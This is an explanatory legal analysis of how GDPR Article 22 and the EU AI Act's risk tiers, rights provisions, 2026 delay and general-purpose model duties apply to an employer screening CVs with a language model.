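# Rights-based and risk-tiered AI laws and how far they reach general-purpose models

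## Rights, risk tiers and general-purpose models: the basic terms

Since about 2021, legislatures on several continents have drafted laws specifically on artificial intelligence, adding to their older laws on privacy, discrimination and unsafe products. The new laws use three kinds of provision. Some provisions give rights to the people an AI system affects, such as the right to have a human reconsider a refusal. Others sort AI systems into tiers by the risk of their use and put heavier duties on the higher tiers. A newer kind puts duties on developers of the most capable models, regardless of how customers use them. The EU, Brazil, South Korea, Canada and several US states have passed or attempted laws that combine these provisions in different proportions. Nearly all of these laws are hard to apply to general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many different tasks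 and which other companies can build into their own products.

Suppose a company trains such a model and sells access to it through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and get text back. An employer with more job applications than its staff can read connects the model to its recruitment software, writes instructions describing a good candidate, and has the model score each CV. Applicants with low scores get a rejection email.

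Law can regulate the company that made the model, by setting what it must test before selling, what it must document, and whom it must warn if something goes wrong. Or it can regulate the employer's use of the model, by setting whether a score alone may decide, what the employer must tell applicants about it, and whether a person must review the result. A rule for the developer covers every customer at once, but the developer may not know that this employer exists. The employer makes the actual decision, so a rule for employers applies to it directly, but the employer did not train the model and has little means of finding out why it scores people as it does.

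### Models and systems

Lawyers distinguish the two places with the words *model* and *system*. The EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has been in force since August 2024. Under its Recital 97, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. (A recital is a passage of the Act's preamble, which courts use to interpret the binding articles.) The same recital lists APIs among the ways of putting a model on the market. So the AI company in the example is selling a model, and the recruitment software that contains the model is a system.

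Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, propose a more technical version. In it, the model is the architecture plus the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the system is the model plus everything around it, including the interface that handles inputs and outputs. They searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for existing definitions, and found 83 for systems and related terms but only 43 for models. The shortage of model definitions is awkward for laws that now give model makers duties of their own.

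Where the line falls between a model and the application built on it can decide who is at fault. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because their own components had led the model to produce the material. Italy's data-protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data in its training, then let it return once OpenAI had added disclosures to the service, although the data may well have remained in the model.

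A *developer* is whoever makes a model or a system and puts it on the market. The EU AI Act uses the word "provider", which *Article 3* defines to cover makers of both models and systems. A *deployer* is whoever uses an AI system in its own work. An employer that builds a model into its own software, as in this example, is arguably both, since the Act's definition of a provider includes those who build a system for their own use.

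### Rights, from data-protection law

An individual right is a claim that the affected person holds, usually against the deployer. For example, a rejected job applicant can demand an explanation from the employer, a chance to contest the result, or a review by a human. A decision about that person triggers the right, and the right usually takes effect after the decision, when any harm has already happened.

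The pattern comes from data-protection law, especially the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016. Its Article 22, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The related recital in the Official Journal of the European Union (2016) gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example, so the applicants above are close to a case the drafters had in mind. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where EU or national law authorises it, or where the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the employer must still offer at least human intervention, a chance for applicants to give their point of view, and a way to contest the decision.

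Article 22 can take effect before or after harm, depending on how it is read. *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) sets out two readings. If the article is a prohibition, the employer may not run a fully automated rejection process unless an exception applies, and the applicant need do nothing. If it is a right that the applicant must invoke, the employer may carry on until somebody objects, and an applicant who doesn't know that software made the decision will not object. The EU's Court of Justice read it as a prohibition in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, a case about credit scores.

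The word "solely" greatly limits the rule. The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, takes it to mean a decision with no meaningful human involvement in its guidance *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*. If a recruiter actually reads each CV alongside its score and sometimes overrules the model, Article 22 probably does not apply, even if the score strongly influences most of the recruiter's decisions.

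### Risk tiers, from product-safety law

A risk-tiered law lists uses of AI, ranks them by how much harm they could do, and attaches duties to each rank. Hiring, credit and similar uses usually fall in a tier that the EU calls "high-risk" and Korea and Canada call "high-impact". The developer owes most of the duties and the deployer owes some, both chiefly to a public authority rather than to the person applying for the job or loan. The system's intended use triggers these duties, and the main ones apply before it goes on sale.

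Scholars and officials have no agreed definition of "risk-based" regulation, according to *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025), which looked at earlier uses of the term in EU food safety and Australian financial supervision. They apply it to almost any regime that analyses and categorises risks before deciding what to regulate.

*An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) traces the Act's approach to the framework that the EU uses for products such as toys and lifts. Under that framework, a manufacturer must make sure a product meets essential safety requirements, show this through a "conformity assessment", and put the CE mark on it. The product can then circulate throughout the EU, while national market surveillance authorities monitor it for problems. The AI Act requires much the same steps for high-risk AI systems.

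For the applicant, the Act's high-risk tier has one clear advantage over Article 22 of the GDPR, which is that it can still apply when a recruiter's involvement rules out the Article 22 right. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) notes that employment decisions are among the Act's listed high-risk purposes. Angene's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (2026) adds that a hiring tool can be high-risk where it materially influences the outcome, even if a human makes the final decision.

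The Act's approach to risk also has a drawback. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and accepts that some risk will remain after the developer has taken precautions. The Oxford Law Blogs (2025) call this "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". Kaminski and Selbst think that such a calculation can suit physical injuries but suits rights violations badly, and that it treats some of these violations as acceptable. That seems right. A toy maker can sensibly aim for a very low rate of injuries, but a low overall error rate does not answer the complaint of a person whom an employer turned down because of her ethnicity. She can take her complaint to a market surveillance authority, but she cannot sue under the Act. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, warn more generally that combining product safety with fundamental rights can fail if lawmakers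 ignore how differently the two traditions work.

### Where general-purpose models fit badly

Both designs were developed with single-purpose software in mind. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that older tools for hiring, lending and tenant screening all helped someone make a decision about a person. They therefore raised the same worries about fairness and accountability, and one set of rules could cover them. A general-purpose model can screen tenants as well, but it can also write children's stories, draft contracts and debug code, and these uses have hardly any risks in common.

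Assigning an AI system to a risk tier requires knowing its intended use, which the AI Act defines as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A model sold for every purpose has no single intended use on which to base a tier. Kaminski and Selbst observe that the scheme presupposes AI that one party develops and another uses for a particular purpose, and that it "breaks down" for general-purpose systems.

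In May 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, tried to close this gap for finished systems. Suppose the employer skips the API and pastes CVs into a ready-made chat assistant. Under the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the assistant is high-risk if its maker presents it as suitable for almost any purpose and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because those uses then count as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising contradicts the exclusion. But if the maker has clearly and consistently excluded hiring, an employer who uses the assistant for hiring anyway has changed its purpose and takes over the provider's obligations.

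The heaviest duties fall on either the maker or the employer using the product, depending on how the maker describes it. Taken literally, the draft guidelines would make a great many ordinary chatbots high-risk. The obvious way for makers to avoid this is to exclude high-risk uses more clearly, which would leave the duties with employers, who know least about the model. The guidelines are also not binding, and this part of them covers AI systems, not models offered on their own through an API.

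A different problem with rights is that they require an affected person, and usually a decision about that person. The hiring case is easy because it has both. If the same model writes code with a security flaw, no one has made a decision about a person, and the people harmed by the flaw may not find out for years.

Even where there is a claimant, the older rights can require information that is hard to get from a general-purpose model. Wang and colleagues give the example of a New Mexico bill, HB 60, which would require disclosure of the owners of the datasets and the "factors in the data" behind an output. A scoring tool trained on a few thousand past applications has such factors, but a language model that learned to predict text from a large part of the internet does not have them in any comparable sense. A general-purpose model is also harder to test. The maker of a purpose-built scorer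 can hold back some past cases with known outcomes and check the tool's predictions against them. A general-purpose model has no single task to check, and its behaviour on any one task changes with each customer's instructions.

### Duties on the model, and training compute

A model-level duty depends on what the model is or can do, not on how it is used. The developer owes it mainly to a regulator. Typical duties are to test for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks found and secure the model against theft, all before any harm occurs, and to report serious incidents if they happen.

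These duties lack the long legal history behind the GDPR and the CE mark. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers added the provisions on general-purpose models afterwards. Kaminski and Selbst note that the conformity assessment central to the rest of the Act does not apply to these models.

Without a specific use to go by, lawmakers need another trigger, usually training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a useful taxonomy of AI laws, mistakenly describes the threshold in a since-revoked US executive order as a number of operations "per second", which is a measure of computer speed. A slow cluster of chips running for a year can put as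 much training compute into a model as a fast one running for a month.

Compute thresholds are practical because developers can estimate compute before they release a model, regulators can check it, and nobody has to predict what customers will do. But compute may not track danger. Wang and colleagues argue that a threshold misses harmful systems that need little computing power, such as bots that spread misinformation, and catches harmless ones that need a lot, such as climate models. Regulating a technique also encourages people to switch to another. When the EU put strict rules on crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to causing random mutations with chemicals and radiation, a method that the rules did not cover and that may be no safer.

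They would generally regulate uses instead, and keep technical triggers for cases where rules about use are impractical, the technology itself poses a severe and plausible danger, and the benefits of the rule outweigh its harms. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models regulation as a game between the creator of a general-purpose model and the specialist who adapts it. It gives another reason not to rely on model-level duties alone, which is that rules that bind only the creator risk giving a "free pass" to specialists who profit from dangerous uses.

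### Two kinds of harm and three questions

How much these objections matter depends on the kind of harm. *Individual harm* is harm to an identifiable person, such as a wrongful refusal of a job or a loan. Harm to a hundred thousand applicants is still individual if each of them could in principle come forward. *Catastrophic harm* means mass death, very large damage or loss of control over AI, and often nobody can identify the victims beforehand. In one much-discussed scenario, a model helps someone build a biological or chemical weapon by pulling together knowledge that used to take years of training to acquire, though that person would still need materials and laboratory skill.

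A right to contest a decision doesn't help when someone uses a model to build weapons, because there is no decision to contest and no claimant until it is too late. Risk tiers help little more, because they depend on a system's intended purpose. No company offers its model for building weapons, and the AI Act treats that use as misuse, which by definition falls outside the intended purpose. Wang and colleagues have doubts about technical triggers, but accept that remedies after the event may be inadequate where damage is catastrophic or irreversible. The case for model-level duties is strongest for such harms. These duties do much less for a rejected job applicant. A model can pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still mark down women with gaps in their CVs because of an instruction the employer wrote.

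AI laws rarely follow a single design. The AI Act has risk tiers, a separate chapter on models and a right to an explanation for some affected people. According to *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, the EU, Canada and Brazil all began by regulating applications and added rules for general-purpose AI later. It is therefore safer to compare individual provisions than to classify a whole law as "rights-based" or "risk-based".

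Three questions matter most when comparing these laws. The first is coverage, meaning which models and systems a provision applies to, such as the model behind an API, an employer's recruitment tool, or both. The second is enforcement, meaning who can act on a breach (a regulator, a state's attorney general or the job applicant), from what date, and with what penalty. The third is whether the provision can deal with individual harm, catastrophic harm or both.

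## The EU AI Act's risk tiers for uses of AI

The EU AI Act sorts uses of AI into four tiers. The top tier is a short list of banned practices. The second covers high-risk systems, which companies may sell only after meeting a long list of requirements. In the third, makers and users of certain other systems must disclose that AI is being used. The fourth covers everything else and imposes almost no duties. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the guiding rule as "the higher the risk, the stricter the rules". The tier depends on the use, so a single general-purpose model can be part of products in all four.

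The high-risk tier, which matters most to job applicants, does not yet apply. The EU postponed it in July 2026 through an amendment that took effect six days before the Act's main start date.

### Prohibited practices

Most of the bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2025. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains their current text. Nobody may use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits, to build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet, or to infer a person's religion or sexual orientation from biometric data. Social scoring is illegal where it leads to unjustified treatment, as are manipulative systems that are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Police may use live face recognition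 in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding abduction victims, and normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority first.

The Act bans employers from using AI to infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban could cover a tool that infers nervousness from a video interview, if an interview counts as the workplace, but it does not cover a tool that scores CVs.

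On 2 December 2026 two more bans began to apply, on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on systems that make child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks either ban if the system is intended to produce such material, or if its design or capabilities make that outcome foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The maker of a general image generator therefore needs safeguards, such as filters or training that makes the model refuse, even if it never intended the product for this use. These bans come closer than any other part of the use-based tiers to regulating a general-purpose product by what it can do, and their drafting suggests that a rule about systems need not depend on intended purpose alone.

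### High-risk systems

An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and that law already requires a third-party check before the product is sold. The July 2026 amendment narrowed this rule. Features that only add convenience or improve performance no longer count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger someone. The amendment also largely removed industrial machinery from the Act, and equivalent requirements will be added to the machinery regulation by August 2028.

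The other route is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment, credit and law enforcement. The employment entry covers placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that filtering includes screening CVs.

Under Article 6(3), a provider can opt out of the high-risk tier for a listed use if the system poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions: it does a narrow procedural task, improves work that a human has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or does only preparatory work for an assessment. Software that puts every CV into the same layout might qualify. The provider makes this judgement itself. It must record its reasons and register the system in an EU database, but the authorities see the reasons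 only if they ask. Providers can never use the opt-out for a system that profiles people.

Companies have had little official help applying these tests. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with worked examples by 2 February 2026. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the Commission published a draft for consultation on 19 May, more than three months late.

### Transparency duties and everything else

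The transparency duties in Article 50 apply whether or not a system is high-risk, and they came into force on schedule on 2 August 2026. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), they cover products that talk to users, generate images, audio, video or text, or score people's emotions or biometrics. Providers of generative systems already on sale had until 2 December to start marking their output as artificial.

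This tier covers many products built on general-purpose models, since most of them converse with users or generate content. But it requires only disclosure. A recruitment chatbot must make clear that it is a machine, but the tier does not restrict what it asks. These duties hardly help an applicant when a model scores her CV without interacting with her.

Spam filters, game characters and most office software fall into the last tier. Their providers and deployers have few duties under the Act beyond supporting "AI literacy" among their staff. The July amendment weakened this duty from ensuring a sufficient level of literacy, as far as companies could, to taking measures to support its development, without having to guarantee any particular level.

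### The CV-screening system under the high-risk duties

The employer in the earlier example, which scores CVs with a general-purpose model, is unlikely to qualify for the exceptions. The European Commission reasons that a similar system, which matches candidates with vacancies, does not qualify because its recommendations directly affect which candidates reach employers. Scoring individual applicants is also profiling, which rules out the exceptions on its own.

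This employer would probably owe both sets of duties because it is both provider and deployer. A company that buys a finished screening tool from a vendor would owe only the deployer's duties.

As provider, the employer starts with a risk management process under Article 9. It must identify the risks the system poses to health, safety or fundamental rights, in normal use and in foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must also choose measures of success in advance and test the system against them before first use. For a CV scorer, one sensible measure would be how often the model rejects women compared with men who have equivalent records.

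Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data for bias and correct what it finds. To do this, the provider may, under strict conditions, process sensitive data such as applicants' ethnicity, which data-protection law normally restricts. The provider must also write technical documentation, make the system log its operation automatically, and design it so that a person can understand, override and stop it. The Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. For example, a recruiter who sees a score of 31 out of 100 before opening a CV could easily trust the score too much.

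The employer then carries out the conformity assessment itself, because among the Annex III uses only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessor. It signs a declaration, applies the CE mark and registers the system. It must keep the documentation for ten years.

As deployer, the employer must put a competent person with real authority in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months, and suspend the system and alert the authorities if it proves dangerous. It must also tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them. Without this notice, few applicants would know to use their GDPR rights.

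The employer cannot inspect the training data of a model that another company made. Article 25 partly addresses this by requiring the model's supplier to agree in writing with the provider of the high-risk system on the information and technical access the provider needs. The Act's separate chapter on general-purpose models adds documentation duties.

An employer that pastes CVs into a ready-made chat assistant becomes the system's provider if it is putting the assistant to a high-risk use. The original maker must then normally cooperate and hand over documentation, unless it has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. The Commission's draft guidelines already give makers a reason to exclude high-risk uses, and this exception gives them another. An employer that ignores the exclusion must meet the provider's duties without the maker's help.

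### Three provisions on rights

The Commission's 2021 proposal gave affected people no individual rights or remedies. According to AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), the version the European Parliament approved in March 2024 included some. The three relevant provisions are an impact assessment, a right to complain and a right to an explanation.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how and how often they will use it, which groups it is likely to affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

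The duty to assess an AI system's effect on people's rights falls on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain systems in credit and insurance. Recital 96 of the Act gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of such public services. Most private employers are not covered. A city council that screens CVs with AI must assess the effect on applicants' rights, but a supermarket chain need not, even if it screens far more people, although it may well have to carry out a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR.

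Article 27 also does not require deployers to drop a system whose fundamental rights impact assessment turns out badly, and it does not entitle the people affected to anything. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, count 23 rights that the Act identifies and argue that AI can affect other rights.

Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach may complain, so a trade union could complain on behalf of applicants who know nothing about the system. The authority takes complaints "into account" in its market surveillance, according to the wording reproduced in RGPD's *Article 85*, but the article promises the complainant neither a decision on her case nor a remedy. The EU justifies this in the European Commission's *Recital 170* on the grounds that EU and national law already provide effective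 remedies. That is partly true of a hiring case, where discrimination law and the GDPR both apply, but an applicant needs to know something about how the employer rejected her before she can use either.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk AI system. It covers systems listed in Annex III, except those in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must also consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand what the European Commission's *Article 86* calls "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

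This right goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR because it omits the word "solely", so it still applies when a recruiter looks at each CV alongside the score. It is unclear how much the score must influence the decision. The matching recital, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* reproduces, covers decisions based "mainly" on the output, but the article does not use that word. The article is the binding text, but an employer facing a claim would quote the recital.

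Article 86 gives the affected person only an explanation, with no right to contest the decision, have a human review it or correct an error. It does not cover systems that are high-risk only through the product route, such as AI in a medical device. It also excludes listed systems whose providers have opted out of the high-risk classification, so a company's own classification can remove another person's right to an explanation. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) finds the article innovative but structurally weak on enforceability and accountability.

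In practice, an employer that used a language model to score the CV may also have no reliable explanation of why the score was 31. It can explain the instructions it wrote for the model and how much weight the recruiter gave the score. To explain the score itself, it depends on the instructions for use, which must include information relevant to explaining the output, but only "where applicable".

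### The delay and what it does to these rights

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act to postpone the start of the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for systems in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union said it did this mainly because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

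The reasons for the delay are sound for some of the duties. A provider has to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and without a standard it has to guess what an authority will accept. But an employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell applicants that AI is scoring them. That duty was delayed because it is in the same chapter as the engineering requirements, and the new timetable, given in RGPD's *Article 113*, postpones the relevant parts of that chapter together.

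| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans in Article 5 | 2 February 2025; the two newest from 2 December 2026 |
| Transparency duties (Article 50) | 2 August 2026; marking by older generative systems from 2 December 2026 |
| Right to complain (Article 85) | 2 August 2026 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| Duties for Annex III systems, including notice to applicants and the Article 27 assessment | 2 December 2027 |
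| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Article 27 is in the postponed part of the Act, so no deployer has to assess anything under it before December 2027. Article 85 is in a later chapter and already applies, but it lets people complain only about breaches of the Act. At present, someone can complain about an emotion-reading tool in an office or a chatbot that hides that it is an AI, but not about an employer that has never tested its CV scorer.

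It is unclear whether the right in Article 86 has any effect yet. The article is in the same chapter as Article 85, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and Article 6, which makes those systems high-risk, does not apply until December 2027. On one reading, there are no such systems yet, so the right covers nothing. On the other, it is enough that Annex III already lists CV screening. Supporters of the second reading can fairly say that lawmakers rewrote the timetable in 2026 and could have postponed Article 86.

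The first reading nevertheless seems more likely. Until Article 6 applies, neither its opt-out nor its profiling rule applies, and there is no settled way to tell which listed systems count as high-risk. The deployer also has no guarantee of receiving the instructions it would need to explain a decision. The recital on the delay does not mention Article 86. Until a court settles the point, an applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86, and the Act does not yet require the employer to tell her that the system exists.

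Some systems will stay outside the high-risk duties after December 2027. The Act has a grace period for systems already on the market, and the Omnibus clarifies that it covers a whole type and model. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of a screening tool before the deadline, it can keep selling copies without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This favours old software that rarely changes. A vendor that rebuilds its product on a newer general-purpose model every few months would probably lose the exemption quickly, but one selling a ten-year-old statistical scorer could keep it for a long time, even though the scorer is quite possibly the worse tool.

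### Whether to weigh rights as risks

Under the Act, providers may sell a high-risk system once they judge the remaining risk acceptable, including the risk to fundamental rights. Scholars disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with this.

Leufer, Hidvegi and Zornetta argue in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* that the AI Act became less able to protect human rights by moving away from the approach of the GDPR, which they regard as rights-based. Leufer and Hidvegi have both worked on AI policy at Access Now, a digital-rights organisation. The Act's text gives their argument a good deal of support. A job applicant can use the GDPR to ask an employer what personal data it holds about her, however harmless its use of the data, but she can ask for an explanation under the AI Act only if the system is on a list, and in borderline cases only if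 the provider agrees that it belongs there.

One reply is that Article 2(7) of the Act expressly leaves the GDPR in place, so the applicant keeps her existing claims and gains whatever the Act adds. Some additions help people who would never have made a claim. If a provider finds and fixes a bias against older candidates before the system goes live, those candidates benefit without knowing there was a problem.

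Another reply, which is correct but answers only part of the objection, is that the GDPR also scales some duties to risk. A company must carry out a data protection impact assessment only where its processing is likely to create a high risk, and the same threshold applies to its duty to tell people that their data has leaked. "Rights-based" and "risk-based" are therefore poor labels for the two laws. But the duties that the GDPR scales are mostly precautions the company must take. A person's right to see her data or have it corrected does not depend on a risk category, whereas the AI Act's right to an explanation does. If Leufer and colleagues are objecting to that difference, their objection is well founded.

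In *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, Mei and Sag (2025) reject the contrast between rights-based and risk-based law. They argue that even the GDPR is risk management in the language of rights, and that the EU regulates technology chiefly to keep a union of many states stable. They support this by comparing EU and US law on privacy, cybersecurity, healthcare, labour and misinformation. They mainly dispute the view, associated with Anu Bradford's book *Digital Empires*, that EU technology law is rights-driven, and the inference that other democracies should copy it. They do not claim that the American approach is better.

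The AI Act fits this description fairly well. Its first article puts the functioning of the internal market ahead of fundamental rights, and most of the high-risk duties are owed to an authority, not to the person affected. The bans fit less well. The Act prohibits indiscriminate scraping of faces for recognition databases, with no exceptions and no threshold of harm, which is hard to describe as balancing interests. The GDPR is an even harder case for Mei and Sag, because people can sue under it and claim compensation. A claim that a person can enforce in court is a right in the ordinary sense, even if the legislators who voted for it mostly wanted a stable market.

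*Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) by Margot Kaminski, which Mei and Sag credit, had already observed that EU AI law is a form of risk regulation, but it did not attack the rhetoric as they do. Her later work with Selbst, discussed above, is more useful on the consequences of choosing risk regulation, a method that suits physical injuries and treats some violations of rights as acceptable. Article 9 supports this point. It applies a test of acceptable risk and covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or better information. Read literally, it excludes a bias that no redesign can reduce, even though such a bias may be the best reason not to sell the system.

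Article 10 of the Act separately requires providers to look for bias and correct it, and discrimination law binds the employer however the provider has assessed the system's risks. A provider's judgement that a risk is acceptable allows it to sell the system, but gives the employer no defence against an applicant it turned down because of her ethnicity. She still has to discover and prove the discrimination, though, and she may not be able to get an explanation of the decision that would help her do so.

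Ebers thinks the Act has the opposite fault. He supports risk-based regulation but argues that the Act isn't truly risk-based, because it relies on closed categories and little evidence and never weighs a system's benefits against its risks. He says it therefore regulates too much in some areas and too little in others. He thinks the EU can largely fix this through guidelines, standards and the Commission's powers to amend the lists. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, supported the research.

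He slightly overstates the case on benefits. Article 7 requires the Commission to consider how large and how likely a system's benefits are when deciding whether to add a use to Annex III. But a provider cannot cite those benefits to reduce its own duties. A hiring tool that demonstrably reduces discrimination compared with the recruiters it replaces has exactly the same duties as one that increases it. A defender of the Act would reply that this is deliberate. If benefits could justify an exemption, the vendor itself would be weighing the hours its tool saves thousands of employers against the few people it wrongly excludes. That reply seems convincing for individual rights, but less so for a medical device, where the same patients often bear the risk and get the benefit.

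Ebers is mostly right about closed categories. The opt-out lets a provider argue that a particular system should not count as high-risk under Annex III, but no authority can add an unlisted system because it has turned out to be dangerous. The Commission can add new uses to the list, and documented harm counts in favour of doing so, but only within the eight existing areas. The closed list gives companies some certainty, since an employer can look up CV screening and learn that it is covered without first commissioning a risk study. However, unless it came in through a regulated product, a harmful use outside the eight areas would stay outside the high-risk tier until Parliament and the member states amended the Act.

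## The EU AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models

The high-risk duties fall mainly on whoever supplies or uses a finished system, so they impose little on the company that trained the model behind the employer's CV scorer. Chapter V of the Act (Articles 51 to 56) gives that company separate duties, which don't depend on what a particular customer does with the model. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also look for large-scale dangers and reduce them, report serious incidents, and secure the model against theft.

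The duties for general-purpose models are already in force, unlike the high-risk duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### How the chapter got into the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal had tiers for unacceptable, high and limited risk but no chapter on models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). A language model sold through an API fitted none of the tiers because it had no intended use. A company that built the model into a hiring tool would have had all of a provider's duties, while the company that trained it would have had almost none.

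Governments had noticed the gap before ChatGPT drew wide attention to it. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its text already had articles on "general purpose AI systems". Those articles would have extended high-risk requirements to such systems and left the Commission to settle the details later. The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and put duties directly on the developers of "foundation models".

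In November 2023, near the end of the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for general-purpose models. They wanted compulsory self-regulation through codes of conduct. Developers would publish "model cards" describing what a model can do and how it was tested, and breaking the code would at first carry no penalty. The three governments argued that the Act should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Ebers, citing the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, reports that France and Germany also lobbied to keep the French start-up Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha below the threshold for the heavier duties.

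The final deal, reached in December 2023, kept binding duties. The three governments still got much of what they wanted, since the heavier duties apply to only a small number of models and a voluntary code supplies most of the detail. But a developer that refuses to sign the code must still meet the duties, which would not have been the case under the November plan.

### Which models count as general-purpose

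The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many downstream products. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. It sets no numerical threshold, so a developer cannot easily tell from it whether a small model is general enough to qualify.

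Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model should count as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines do not bind developers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The Commission chose a threshold of 10^23 operations because that is typical for training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). A model with 10^9 parameters and 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^9 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^23 operations. Such a model is small enough to run on a phone, so the threshold is low. The consultation draft had set it at 10^22, according to Orrick's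 *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised it tenfold because the models below 10^23 in its examples came from academic groups and non-profits, which had trained them purely for research.

The indicator has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is too narrow to count, even at 10^24 FLOP. Weather models don't count either, however much compute they use, because they produce neither language nor pictures and do only one kind of task. But a model below 10^23 FLOP counts if it is unusually versatile. Because the indicator also depends on what a model can produce, it is less likely than a compute threshold alone to catch harmless climate models, which partly answers a concern raised by Wang and colleagues.

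Many companies train an existing model further instead of building one from scratch. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. A company that becomes a provider this way has documentation and copyright duties only for its modification. An employer that fine-tunes a large model on its own past hiring decisions would use a tiny fraction of the original compute, so it would not become a model provider, but it would still be the provider of a high-risk system.

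The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third compute threshold. The threshold seems reasonable for documentation, since a new file for every small adaptation would be of little use. It works less well for safety, because training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take very little compute and may change its risk more than much heavier training in medicine or law. The guidelines leave room to address this, since the threshold is only an indicator and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But a company that falls below the threshold and checks nothing else will conclude that it has no obligations.

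### Duties on every general-purpose model

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties. The developer must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, on request. It must also give information to companies that want to build the model into their own products. It must have a copyright policy for respecting rights holders' choice, under EU copyright law, to reserve their works from text and data mining. And it must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template. Developers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

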